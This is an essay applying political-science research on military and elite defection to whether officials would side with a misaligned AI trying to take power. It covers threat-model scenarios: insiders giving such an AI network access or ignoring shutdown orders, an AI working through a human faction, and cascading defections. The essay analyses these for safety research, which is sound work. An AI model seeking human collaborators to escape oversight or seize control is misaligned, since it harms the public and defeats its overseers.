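# Would officials defect to a misaligned AI? Where models of regime collapse fail and what still applies

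## How defection research explains officials changing sides

Defection research in political science studies why military officers, ministers, security chiefs and other insiders abandon a government in trouble, often for the side they expect to win. Most of it deals with dictatorships, because a dictator's own soldiers often decide whether he survives. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) cites a dataset in which a third of the autocratic leaders who lost power between 1950 and 2012 fell to coups by soldiers or other insiders, and only 7 percent to nonviolent mass protest. Protest has toppled more of them since the 1980s, but its success also depends heavily on what the army does.

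If an advanced AI system tried to take power from human governments, some officials might help it, or stand aside, because they expected it to win. Nobody has observed such a defection, so human cases are a natural place to look for guidance. But applying them to an AI relies on analogy at every step, and some of the analogies may fail.

The *incumbent* is the side in power. In the AI case, that means the human governments, armed forces and companies able to stop or contain an AI. The *challenger* is the side trying to replace the incumbent. It can be an opposition movement, a coup group or a *misaligned AI*, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. *Defection* means withdrawing support from the incumbent in a way that helps the challenger, whether by joining it or by refusing to act. A security chief who gave a misaligned AI access to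 a protected network would be defecting, as would the head of an AI company who deliberately failed to act on an order to shut the system down. Both are *elites*, people whose positions give them unusual influence over the outcome.

*Regime collapse* happens when the incumbent can no longer get its orders carried out and loses power. Many regimes in crisis never reach that point. *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (Eschenauer-Engler, 2023) adopts a definition of a crisis as "an urgent situation requiring immediate action by the incumbents to maintain power". Scholars usually call a crisis horizontal if it starts inside the ruling elite, typically as a coup, and vertical if it starts with mass protest. A crisis caused by a misaligned AI working inside the computers of governments and companies would not fit either class well.

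### Exit, resistance and loyalty

It is tempting to ask only whether an army stayed loyal or defected. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, give soldiers who receive an order to suppress mass unrest three choices:

- *Exit*: they stay in the barracks or go into exile.
- *Resistance*: they fight for the challenger or start a coup.
- *Loyalty*: they use force to defend the regime.

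Exit and resistance both count as defection in the sense used above, but exit is usually less dangerous for the person choosing it. It is also harder for outsiders to see. In the first days of an uprising, an observer may not be able to tell whether a unit has abandoned the ruler or has received no orders.

Albrecht and Ohl compared Syria, Bahrain and Yemen, which all had uprisings in 2011 and rulers who had long used patronage (jobs, money, protection or status in return for political support) to tie the armed forces to themselves. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and witnesses. In a summary for general readers in The Washington Post, *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* (2016), they argued that a soldier's place in the hierarchy explains more of his behavior than his religious or ethnic identity does.

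Their framework is a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) gives orders to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whom the principal cannot fully monitor. An army under a dictator has two such relationships. The ruler orders his top commanders to put down the revolt, and the commanders order their subordinates to do it.

Commanders are very likely to obey early in an uprising, because they already belong to the political elite and nobody yet knows who will win. Albrecht and Ohl found that commanders preferred the limited but certain rewards of staying to the chance of gaining more influence by leaving. Even when the potential reward is high, a senior officer will consider a power grab with a low chance of success only in narrow circumstances.

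Ordinary soldiers may have less reason than their commanders to want the regime to survive an uprising. Service is mainly a job for them, they may have little hope of promotion, and they are the ones who shoot and get shot at. But they also have much less freedom to act on their preferences. Their behavior depends largely on their commander's leverage over them, especially his ability to monitor them and punish disobedience.

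In Bahrain, both relationships held. The commanders had a strong interest in preserving the status quo, since members of the ruling family would have lost their positions under reform. The country is small, and commanders could watch their soldiers closely. Almost all military personnel obeyed the regime's orders to clear the protest sites.

The Syrian high command also stayed loyal to President Bashar al-Assad throughout the conflict. In the spring of 2011, it limited desertion from the lower ranks by having overlapping security and intelligence services watch the troops. This control weakened over time, and many lower-ranking soldiers joined the resistance or left the country. The army lost fighting capacity but kept its basic structure.

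In Yemen, the army's defections began higher up. General Ali Mohsen joined the resistance after the earliest days, when the political situation was most uncertain, as the demonstrations continued and he considered his own marginalization and the likelihood that the president's son would soon inherit power. His subordinates followed him because he paid their salaries directly. Whole units changed sides, and the state's coercive apparatus virtually dissolved.

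These accounts are convincing, but three cases from one region in one year cannot show how much hierarchy matters relative to other factors. Bahrain is the hardest to interpret because its commanders' family ties, sect and careers all gave them reason to defend the king. The Washington Post article acknowledges that sectarian divisions may have affected soldiers' attitudes there.

Evidence on coups gives some independent support to the point about rank. Eschenauer-Engler and Bastian Herre coded the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Civilian insiders and high-ranking officers led slightly more than half of them, and officers of middle or low rank led the rest. Eschenauer-Engler argues that senior officers have less reason to attempt a coup, because they live well under the regime, but a better chance of succeeding, because other soldiers obey them. Junior officers have more to gain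 but are less likely to succeed. Peaceful mass protest raises the risk of coups at every rank, especially by junior officers. She argues that protest improves their chances because much of the population may accept a coup that removes the dictator. Violent mobilization encourages coups by senior officers but has no consistent effect on coups by junior officers.

### The forty endgames

Case studies show how an officer might reason, but not how often armies defect. Croissant and colleagues tried to count the defections. They call it a "dictator's endgame" when a mostly peaceful mass movement demands that the ruler go, any attempts to calm it with negotiation and reform have failed, the police cannot contain it, and the ruler needs the army to stay in power.

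They started with NAVCO 2.0, a dataset of campaigns against governments from 1946 to 2006, and extended it to 2014 using other databases, press and scholarly sources, and interviews with experts. This gave them 79 mostly nonviolent campaigns that demanded a new regime or at least a new leader. They then dropped every campaign that had met less than medium-scale repression, reasoning that a dictator calls in the army only after his police have tried and failed. This left 40 endgames. For each one they recorded the military's initial reaction, treating the military leadership's decision as the army's.

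In 19 of the 40 cases, the army used large-scale violence against the protesters. In 15, it shifted its loyalty by staying in barracks, as in Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1989, or by openly backing the opposition, as in the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011. In the other six, including Egypt in 2011, officers staged a coup. In total, 21 of the 40 armies abandoned the ruler.

Rulers usually lost office after a defection. All six coups removed the ruler, and in 13 of the 15 loyalty shifts he left office within a year. But rulers also lost office within a year in 12 of the 19 cases of repression. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, and the Politburo soon pushed out the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, anyway. In Venezuela in 1958, a crackdown gave way to mutinies, and President Marcos Pérez Jiménez fled.

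The survey gives each army a single code based on its first reaction, so it misses people who obey at first and defect later, as well as splits within an army. It lists Yemen in 2011 as a case of repression, for example, although Albrecht and Ohl describe an army that broke in two. The survey's count probably understates how much defection occurs before a crisis ends.

The BTI Project's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame* excludes protests in democracies and armed insurrections. The incumbents facing a misaligned AI would include elected governments and private companies, so the behavior of armies in forty dictatorships is only indirect evidence about either.

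Croissant and colleagues also looked at which conditions went with repression. The table's middle column gives their counts, and the right-hand column is derived by subtraction from the totals of 19 repressions and 40 cases.

| Condition | Repression where it held | Repression elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The regime was military-led | 9 of 12 | 10 of 28 |
| The ruler had picked officers by ethnicity, sect, region or similar ties | 11 of 17 | 8 of 23 |
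| The military had a troubling human-rights record | 14 of 25 | 5 of 15 |
| A rival security agency watched or balanced the army | 12 of 28 | 7 of 12 |
| The protest movement was socially diverse | 15 of 34 | 4 of 6 |

Picking loyal officers worked better for dictators than setting up rival forces. A rival force can breed resentment in the regular army. Of the 28 rulers who used one, 11 saw their militaries shift loyalty and five faced a coup. A hand-picked officer corps has fewer ties to the rest of society, and its survival depends more closely on the dictator's. The diversity of the protest movement seemed to make little difference, since most movements were diverse whether or not the army fired on them.

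A military's human-rights record relates differently to loyalty shifts than to coups. Militaries with cleaner records shifted loyalty in 9 of 15 cases, while those with troubling records did so in 6 of 25. Yet militaries with troubling records carried out five of the six coups. This may be because officers who fear prosecution would rather remove the ruler themselves and control what follows than leave their fate to the opposition. None of the differences can establish a cause, because there are so few cases and several of these conditions are often present in the same country. According to the paper, no single factor perfectly predicts how a military will respond.

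Eschenauer-Engler later looked for combinations of conditions in 24 of these crises. She used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that marks each condition as present or absent and finds the combinations that go with an outcome. Her five conditions were the material benefits of the military leadership, preferential recruitment from a particular social group, the unity of the military, conscription and earlier involvement in internal repression. Two combinations led to repression:

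- The leadership enjoyed material benefits and the military was united. This covers China in 1989, Burma in 1988 and 2007, and Thailand in 1992.
- The leadership enjoyed material benefits and came from a favored minority group, and the country had conscription. This covers Syria, Libya and Yemen in 2011.

Military leaders did not use repression when they were not receiving large material benefits, as in Eastern Europe in 1989 and 1990. They also refrained when the military was divided and its leaders did not come disproportionately from a minority group, as in the Philippines in 1986 and South Korea in 1987.

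Material benefits appear in nearly all of these combinations, and Eschenauer-Engler concludes that military leaders who refuse to shoot seldom do so out of a heartfelt desire for democracy. She may well be right, but one of her five conditions measures benefits and none measures conviction, so her analysis could not have found much evidence for conviction even if it had mattered.

Studies of individual crises lead to a similar view. Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer's *The "dictator's endgame"* (2018), which compares Burma in 1988, Sudan in 1985 and East Germany in 1989, argues that a military defends the dictator when its leaders' physical and economic well-being depends on his staying in office. The project page for *The Dictator's Endgame*, a research project that the German institute GIGA ran with Heidelberg University, adds that dictators fell when they could not credibly promise military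 leaders benefits for staying loyal and threaten them with severe enough punishment for defecting.

### The choice as an inequality

In all of these findings, an official compares what will happen to a defector with what will happen to someone who stays loyal, and weights the comparison by the challenger's chance of winning. The inequality below is an original illustration of that choice. Its numbers are invented, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better for the official.

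- q is the challenger's chance of winning.
- c is the chance that a victorious challenger keeps its promise to the defector.
- R is the defector's payoff if the challenger keeps the promise.
- B is the defector's payoff if the challenger breaks it.
- N is a loyal official's payoff if the challenger wins.
- S is a loyal official's payoff if the incumbent survives.
- P is a defector's payoff if the incumbent survives.

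If the challenger wins, a defector can expect cR + (1−c)B. If the incumbent survives, the defector gets P. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore

q[cR + (1−c)B] + (1−q)P.

An official who stays loyal gets N if the challenger wins and S if it loses, so the expected payoff from loyalty is

qN + (1−q)S.

Suppose that the official's own choice does not affect q. Setting the first expression above the second and rearranging, the official defects when

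q[cR + (1−c)B − N] > (1−q)(S − P).

The square bracket is the *treatment gap*, the difference between what a defector and a loyal official can expect if the challenger wins. S − P is what an official loses by having defected if the incumbent survives. If the treatment gap is positive, the official defects once q exceeds (S − P) / (treatment gap + S − P).

Take an army officer in a human uprising. If the regime survives, loyalty is worth S = 10 and defection brings prison, at P = −20. If the opposition wins, a loyal officer loses his career and perhaps his freedom, at N = −10. The opposition has promised defectors good posts, at R = 15. If it breaks the promise it leaves them alone with nothing, at B = 0, and the officer puts the chance that it will keep its word at c = 0.7. The treatment gap is then

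0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 − (−10) = 20.5.

Defecting to the losing side leaves the officer 10 − (−20) = 30 worse off than staying loyal. He defects once q passes 30 / 50.5, or about 0.59, so he must think the opposition is more likely than not to win, but he does not need to be sure.

Changing one number at a time reproduces some of the behavior in the case studies. If monitoring breaks down, as it did in Syria's lower ranks, a deserter is much more likely to get away. Raising P from −20 to 0 to reflect this lowers the threshold to about 0.33. In Yemen, both sides of the inequality seem to have changed for General Mohsen. The continuing protests presumably raised his estimate of q, while the expected succession of the president's son reduced S, what he could hope to gain by staying loyal.

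The human-rights finding is a little less obvious. An officer who ordered torture has much to fear from an opposition victory, but that fear pushes him toward defection only if defecting would protect him. Suppose the most the opposition will offer is to let him go home (R = 0), and a broken promise would bring the same punishment as loyalty (B = N = −10). With the other numbers unchanged, the treatment gap shrinks to 7 and the threshold rises to about 0.81. If he expected the same punishment whatever he did, the gap would be zero and he would have no material reason to defect at any q, even if he was certain that the regime was finished. His incentive to defect therefore depends on the gap, however bad defeat would be in itself, and the same holds when the challenger is an AI.

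The inequality treats q as fixed, although one defection can make the next more likely and start a cascade. It also does not fit a *pivotal official*, whose own choice noticeably changes the challenger's chance of winning, such as a general who takes whole divisions with him. A pivotal official has to compare two values of q, one for each choice. Finally, the inequality leaves out things an official may care about that are hard to put on the same scale as a salary or a prison term, such as the lives of the people in the street.

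For the purpose of comparing challengers, though, the useful thing about the inequality is what it takes for granted about the side making the offer. As a model of human defection it makes five assumptions about the challenger:

- The challenger and the defector share an identity, whether a nation, a religion, a class or simply being human, which lets the official imagine a place on the other side.
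- The challenger needs human force to win, so that an officer's decision to change sides or hold fire is worth paying for.
- The challenger still has a use for defectors after it has won, which gives it a reason to go on providing R.
- Officials can believe the challenger's promises, so that c is well above zero.
- Defectors can escape the fate of the people they abandon, so that a defector's expected payoff after the challenger's victory is better than N.

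## Shared identity between defectors and the challenger

People often explain an army's refusal to fire on a crowd by saying that the soldiers and the protesters were the same people. A shared nation, religion or ethnic group can affect the outcome in at least three ways. Soldiers may be unwilling to hurt people like themselves. Officers may find it easier to trust an opposition whose leaders they know. An official can often tell from his own identity whether the other side would accept him or treat him as an enemy. The distinction between restraint, trust and acceptance matters because an AI could make up for the lack of some of them more easily than others.

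### Reluctance to shoot

Protesters sometimes fraternize with soldiers, approaching them as friends to make them less willing to shoot. Ketchley's *The army and the people are one hand!* (2014) describes how this began in Cairo on 28 January 2011, when a column of tanks and armored vehicles drove into Tahrir Square. Protesters threw stones at the vehicles, set them on fire, and pulled soldiers out and beat them. Minutes later, the same protesters were chanting praise for the army, posing for photographs with soldiers and sharing food with them. In his doctoral thesis, Ketchley finds that protesters who fraternized made "situational, emotional claims" on the troops' loyalty.

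Shared nationality did not prevent the fighting, since nearly everyone in the square was Egyptian the whole time. The protesters had to make their shared nationality matter through what they did next. We also can't tell from these scenes how much fraternization affected the outcome, because Egypt's generals had their own reasons for not defending President Hosni Mubarak.

Civilians expect a soldier's background to matter. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* reports an online experiment, run during Algeria's mass protests of 2019, that reminded some Algerians that most of their army was conscripted. The reminder made people expect less repression and made them more willing to protest. But this is evidence about protesters' beliefs rather than soldiers' behavior. The Syrian, Libyan and Yemeni armies of 2011 all had conscripts too, and their commanders still used them against crowds.

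Whether soldiers defect also depends on how protesters behave. *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) reports that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than violent ones to cause large shifts of loyalty in the security forces, though only for some types of disloyalty. Soldiers who might refuse to shoot an unarmed crowd can still fight back if they are shot at.

Some rulers avoid this reluctance by sending men who have little in common with the victims. Allen (2019), in *Unpacking Ethnic Stacking*, studied the security forces of Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan from 1989 to 2019. As many as 60 percent of the regular army's enlisted men came from western regions such as Darfur and South Kordofan. The army fought badly against rebels in the south and in Darfur, and the government turned to tribal and ethnic militias, recruited mostly among Arabs, which attacked civilians from other groups. Allen also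 notes that militias were cheap and that the regular forces lacked cohesion, so reluctance to shoot was at most part of the reason for using militias.

### Whose assurances officers trust

An officer who is willing to abandon the ruler still has to judge whether the opposition will keep its word. Morency-Laflamme (2018) studied this problem by comparing pro-democracy uprisings in two neighboring West African countries, Benin (1989–1990) and Togo (1990–1993). He found that officers were more likely to ally with the opposition when the movement was united and nonviolent, when its leaders had social ties to military personnel, and when its promises addressed the military's interests.

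In Benin, the army was ethnically mixed. By one estimate he cites, 90 percent of military personnel had stopped supporting President Mathieu Kérékou during the crisis. In Togo, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma had filled the army with loyalists who had a strong stake in keeping him. The national conference called to negotiate Togo's transition then passed resolutions demanding the forced retirement of many senior officers, the arrest of some who were close to Eyadéma, and a complete overhaul of recruitment. These demands gave officers reason to fear the opposition even if they believed it was honest.

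A comparison of only two countries cannot separate the effect of social ties from the effect of how differently the two presidents had built their armies. Still, it suggests that shared identity helps mainly by giving people acquaintances and information. A general may trust an opposition leader because they went to the same school, or because a cousin can vouch for him.

### Officers with nowhere to go

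*Ethnic stacking* is the practice of filling an army, or its most important posts, with members of the ruler's ethnic or religious group. In the forty endgames, armies were more likely to use repression if the ruler had picked their officers by ethnic or religious ties. *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (McLauchlin, 2010) offers an explanation based on rebellions in Syria, Jordan and Iran.

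A ruler who relies on individual rewards and punishments needs officers to keep believing that he will survive to deliver them. If a rebellion makes some officers doubt this, they have a reason to leave, and their departure gives others a reason to follow, so the regime can collapse because people expect it to. A ruler who instead favors one ethnic group labels soldiers in advance as loyal or disloyal according to their group, and gives them strong incentives to behave accordingly. When the excluded group rebels, its members in the army may desert, but the favored soldiers stay.

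A ruler who relies on individual incentives is vulnerable to any rise in q, the challenger's chance of winning in the earlier inequality. Ethnic preference protects a ruler by shrinking the treatment gap, because the rebels may punish a favored officer even if he joins them.

*Unconditional Loyalty* (Alsaadi 2025) tested a more specific version of this idea on authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. It identified 71 minority autocracies, in which a group with less than 45 percent of the relevant population held power and recruited heavily from its own members. Some excluded a single ethnic majority, as in Bahrain, Assad's Syria and apartheid South Africa, while others excluded several smaller groups. The table compares the regimes that excluded a single majority with other autocracies. The figures for challenges cover 1945 to 2013.

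| Outcome | Minority regimes excluding one majority | Other autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Survived for 25 years | 58% | 25% |
| Broke down in a given year | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Lost to a challenge from outside the regime | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Had major elite defections during a challenge | 3.6% | 11.5% |

Minority regimes that excluded several smaller groups were not significantly more durable than other autocracies. Sharing the ruler's ethnicity was therefore not enough to keep elites loyal. Alsaadi argues that elites also had to fear permanent domination by one united majority. In Malawi in 1992, where no group had a majority, the elites around President Hastings Banda accepted elections because they expected to find coalition partners and split the opposition vote.

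The results come from a small number of regimes, which may differ from other autocracies in ways that nobody measured. Alsaadi got a similar result after matching regimes on characteristics such as wealth, population and colonial history. This makes unmeasured differences a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

The study also draws on 25 interviews about Bahrain, where a Sunni monarchy rules a Shiite majority. In 2011, the mostly Shiite opposition tried hard to reassure Sunnis. It chanted slogans about national unity, and most of its traditional factions asked for a constitutional monarchy rather than a republic. Few Sunnis believed they would be safe. Some Sunnis who joined the protests reported that relatives stopped speaking to them and neighbors dumped garbage at their doors. Almost all the state elites who defected were Shiites.

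Alsaadi's account is compatible with Albrecht and Ohl's emphasis on hierarchy. Fear of the majority can explain why commanders wanted to crush the protests, and close monitoring can explain why their subordinates obeyed.

At first glance, shared identity seems to explain why the Egyptian and Syrian armies responded differently to protests in 2011. Egypt's soldiers and protesters were overwhelmingly Sunni Muslims, and the army announced on 31 January that it would not use force against the people's "legitimate demands". In Syria, the Assad family and most senior officers came from the Alawite minority, which made up about 11.5 percent of the population. The Syrian army fired on protesters, and its soldiers defected only slowly at first. Most of those who did defect were Sunnis, according to the literature review in van den Berg's *Military Defection in the MENA Region* (2019).

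But identity cannot be the whole explanation. The review also describes research that attributes the Egyptian army's decision to its business interests. Mubarak's son Gamal, a likely successor, planned reforms that threatened them. After Mubarak fell, the generals ruled Egypt themselves for more than a year. Silverman, in *The Arab Military in the Arab Spring* (2012), compares five possible influences on the armies of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria, including ethnic favoritism, patronage and tactical control. He rejects any single cause and argues that a regime's control over its soldiers often matters more than what they want. White (2023) criticizes expectations about Syrian officers that oversimplified ethnic divisions and neglected the officers' professional and economic incentives.

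Even the most dependable groups can abandon a ruler. Bashir appointed officers from a few northern Arab tribes to key posts and forced out as much as a third of the officer corps in his first five years, yet his own generals removed him in 2019. Alsaadi lists Sudan among the countries where the rulers did not face a single majority group, so Bashir's fall does not contradict the theory. The fall of the Assad regime is harder to reconcile with "largely unconditional" loyalty. In December 2024, after 54 years in power, the regime collapsed within two weeks as much of its army abandoned its positions.

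### What an AI lacks

In all these conflicts, both sides were human, so being human gave nobody a reason to prefer one of them. If the challenger is an AI, officials have a reason to side with the incumbent because only the incumbent is human like them.

Restraint, the reluctance to harm one's own kind, changes most clearly when the challenger is an AI. A soldier ordered to clear a square may have to kill people who speak his language, whereas an engineer ordered to cut power to a data center does not have to kill anyone. The engineer might still hesitate if obeying could hurt people, for example because hospitals depended on the computers there or human supporters of the AI blocked the entrance. Without such risks, restraint discourages defection, at least for an official who understands that the AI may use his help to hurt people.

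An AI also lacks the relatives, classmates and old comrades who vouch for a human opposition. An official might get to know it in other ways, such as by working with it for years, but could not tell from familiarity alone what it would do after winning. This leaves open whether the AI could give officials other reasons to believe its promises.

Acceptance by the challenger may be the hardest part of shared identity for a misaligned AI to replace. A Sunni officer in Egypt could assume that a post-Mubarak government would have a place for Sunni officers, because it would have to consist of people much like him. No human belongs to a misaligned AI's group. In that respect, human officials are closer to the favored officers of a minority regime, who expect the challenger to see them as members of the group it is replacing.

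This comparison probably exaggerates their loyalty. Bahraini Sunnis had privileges to protect, heard constant warnings about the Shiite majority, and punished members of their own community who broke ranks. Humans have no comparable experience of guarding against a nonhuman rival, and they may not feel strong loyalty to humanity until they see a threat. They may not see one if the AI looks like a useful tool.

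A misaligned AI could also avoid the problem by supporting a human faction. An official might then believe he was helping his own party or country win, even if the AI would end up in control. Rulers have long shaped group loyalties for their own ends. *Unpacking “Stacking”* argues that the identities they use to build armies are malleable, and that leaders can manufacture new ones and provoke rivalry within a favored group. If an AI acted through a faction, the findings on human identity would apply again, because the official would be choosing between two groups of people.

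### Attachment and belief in succession

Attachment or ideology could substitute for a shared nation or religion. Someone who loves an AI, or thinks that AI ought to replace humanity, might defect to it without having anything else in common with it.

The earlier inequality can show what difference this would make. Let A be the value that an official places on having helped the AI, whatever happens afterwards. It adds to the payoff from defecting, so the official defects when

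q × (treatment gap) + A > (1−q)(S − P).

Suppose the AI would treat defectors and loyal officials the same, so the treatment gap is zero. With the army officer's invented numbers, S − P is 30. If he gives the AI a 50 percent chance of winning, he defects only if A exceeds 15. At 90 percent, A only has to exceed 3. An official with a strong enough attachment might therefore help an AI that had promised him nothing, even if he expected it to lose.

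There is good evidence that people can become attached to AI systems. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users said they had lost a friend or a partner, and within days the company restored access for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next month, people petitioned to keep it, even though OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

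OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company claimed at the time. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definitions and detection methods, and it does not measure what any of them would do for the chatbot.

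In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of text or voice conversation with a chatbot and followed them for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. But they chose how much to use it, so the correlation does not show that heavy use made them dependent.

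The people who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted a company to keep offering a product, which is very different from betraying a government or an employer for a reward. They risked little and had no access to anything that could help the model take power. Many were attached to a particular personality, and might have felt no loyalty to another model and no sympathy for a plan to overthrow anyone.

In an older and slightly closer case, Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. By his own account, he put it in touch with a lawyer at its request. He also published conversations with it, and Google fired him for violating its confidentiality and data security policies. Lemoine risked his job for an AI, apparently out of conviction. But he acted openly and was trying to protect the system, not help it defeat humans.

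Belief in AI succession is more directly about who should have power. Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), recalls an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as a natural next step in cosmic evolution and called Elon Musk "specieist" for siding with humans. In September 2025, the computer scientist Richard Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that succession by digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable, and encouraged people to view it positively.

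These people are influential, and someone with their views could one day have access that a misaligned AI could use. But predicting or welcoming AI replacing humanity does not commit a person to helping any AI that tries to seize power now. Daniel Faggella, who organized a symposium on succession in San Francisco in June 2025, uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. A misaligned AI might have none of the qualities he values, and it would have to persuade believers that it was the successor they had in mind.

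This objection shows that defection does not require a shared identity. Human spies have also acted from conviction. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union because he was a communist. Even if only one person in a thousand would consider helping, a single official with enough access could matter a great deal. But such a person would not be making the calculation that defection research usually describes, in which officials leave a losing side hoping the winner will treat them well.

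### The Tlaxcalan alliance

People have also joined strangers for practical reasons. Defection to the enemy is more common in ethnic wars than is widely thought, according to a GSDRC summary of research by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Staniland (2012) argues that deadly competition between rebel factions can drive one of them to side with the government. He developed this explanation from the case of Sunni insurgents in Iraq and also examined it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka. Such defectors do not have to feel any kinship with their new allies, because their own side has become more dangerous to them.

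The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a more extreme example. When Hernán Cortés marched inland in 1519, the Mexica, often called the Aztecs, led an alliance of cities that dominated central Mexico. The Mexica had fought Tlaxcala, an independent group of city-states, for decades without conquering it. They had surrounded it and cut it off from trade in goods such as salt and cotton.

Tlaxcala shared no religion, language or history with the Spaniards, and at first attacked them. After costly battles in September 1519 failed to destroy the newcomers, its leaders made peace and joined them against the Mexica. Both sides then tried to turn the agreement into something closer to kinship. Tlaxcalan lords gave daughters to Spanish captains, and one daughter, baptized Doña Luisa, had children with Pedro de Alvarado.

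The alliance faced a harder test in 1520. On the night of 30 June, the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could probably have killed them all. Mexica envoys offered Tlaxcala peace and an alliance. Xicotencatl the Younger, a commander who had fought the Spaniards in 1519, wanted to accept, but Maxixcatzin and other leaders preferred to keep the Spanish alliance.

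This was a strong bargaining position. According to later Tlaxcalan accounts, Cortés promised a share of the spoils, permanent freedom from tribute, and control of neighboring places including Cholula. The evidence for these terms is weak, because much of it comes from testimony that Tlaxcalans gave decades afterwards, when they were petitioning the Spanish Crown for privileges. But the Tlaxcalans who allied with Cortés had an understandable interest in such terms, because they hoped to defeat an old enemy and take over part of its power.

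Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities fought alongside at most about a thousand Spaniards in the siege of Tenochtitlan, which fell in August 1521. Xicotencatl the Younger left the campaign that year, and Cortés had him hanged before the city fell.

Charles Gibson's *Tlaxcala in the Sixteenth Century* (1952) describes the province under Spanish rule. The Tlaxcalans did not get Cholula and had to pay tribute in maize, but they did receive real privileges. The Crown kept the province under its direct authority instead of granting its labor and tribute to a private Spaniard, and indigenous nobles ran the town government. In 1535, the Crown gave Tlaxcala a coat of arms and the title of Loyal City. Tlaxcalans sent delegations to Spain to defend their position. In 1591, when the authorities wanted settlers for the northern frontier, four hundred Tlaxcalan families went in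 return for further privileges, including exemption from tribute.

None of this protected the Tlaxcalans from the epidemics that killed most of the population over the century. Even so, Spain treated them better than many of the peoples they had helped to defeat, though the difference was smaller than the one they said Cortés had promised.

Tlaxcala is an imperfect example of defection because it had never been loyal to the Mexica. It is more like a small country that sides with an AI against a powerful neighbor than an official who betrays his own government. Ixtlilxochitl, a prince of Texcoco, is closer to an elite defector. His city belonged to the Mexica-led alliance, but he had lost a struggle over its throne, and he brought his followers over to Cortés. Like the Tlaxcalans, he wanted to defeat a human rival.

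### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism* (1972), the historian Ronald Robinson gave a general account of why people worked with foreign rulers. He argued that empires depended on how local people responded as well as on what Europeans wanted, which had been the focus of earlier theories. European governments were unwilling to pay for enough soldiers and officials to rule by force alone, so they needed chiefs, landlords, merchants and clerks to keep order, collect taxes and organize trade.

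Robinson called these people collaborators, but did not mean that they were traitors. They often had aims of their own, and the same ruler might resist Europeans at one time and work with them at another. Each collaborator had to maintain two bargains, one with the Europeans, who could offer trade, weapons, offices or protection from rivals, and one with his own society, whose cooperation made him useful to them. If the Europeans demanded too much and gave him too little, he lost authority at home and could no longer deliver what they wanted. The Europeans then had to give up some of their aims or intervene directly at greater cost.

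Colonial governments tried to keep collaborators divided, favoring some groups and then others so that their opponents could not unite. This worked as long as enough people saw an advantage in collaborating. Robinson attributed the end of colonial rule to rulers running out of people willing to work with them.

His theory makes shared identity look much less important. The British in India could offer an official a salary and a position he valued, without having to persuade him that he was British. But the identity he shared with his own people still mattered, because he was useful only if they kept listening to him. An AI that wanted a general for his authority over troops would have the same problem, since his soldiers might stop obeying him if they learned whom he was working for.

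These cases rule out the strong claim that people will join only a challenger they identify with. Someone who fears or hates a human rival may accept help from almost anyone, and divisions between countries, companies or factions could give an AI similar openings. The weaker parts of the argument hold up better. The Tlaxcalans were fighting old enemies, so their alliance with the Spaniards does not show that people readily help strangers against those they consider their own. And although the Spaniards were foreign, they could marry into local families, share a religion with converts, and grant land and titles. An AI would have to imitate or replace these human ways of making a place for an ally.

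Conquest is also a limited guide because every conqueror in history has needed human help to fight and govern. Cortés needed Tlaxcala's warriors, food and porters, and colonial governments still needed local staff after they had won. Robinson noted that European settlers could take over much of the collaborators' role, and where settlers came in large numbers, indigenous people usually had less to bargain with. But the settlers were people too, with land to farm and towns to supply. An official therefore cannot infer from the bargains people struck with Cortés or the British what to expect from an AI that could fight and govern without human help.

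## Whether an AI needs human force to win

A ruler who orders a crackdown needs other people to pass on the order, drive the trucks, guard the ministries and fire on the crowd. If enough of them refuse, the order has no effect. This is why most of the rulers in the forty endgames lost office once their armies abandoned them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways this veto restrains a government. The government cannot do too much harm to its soldiers, police and intelligence officers, or to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand by while somebody else did. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organizations. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

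A challenger depends on people too. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson summarizes *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, and most want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they gather the senior officers, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest would prefer the old government, because nobody can safely find out what the others think.

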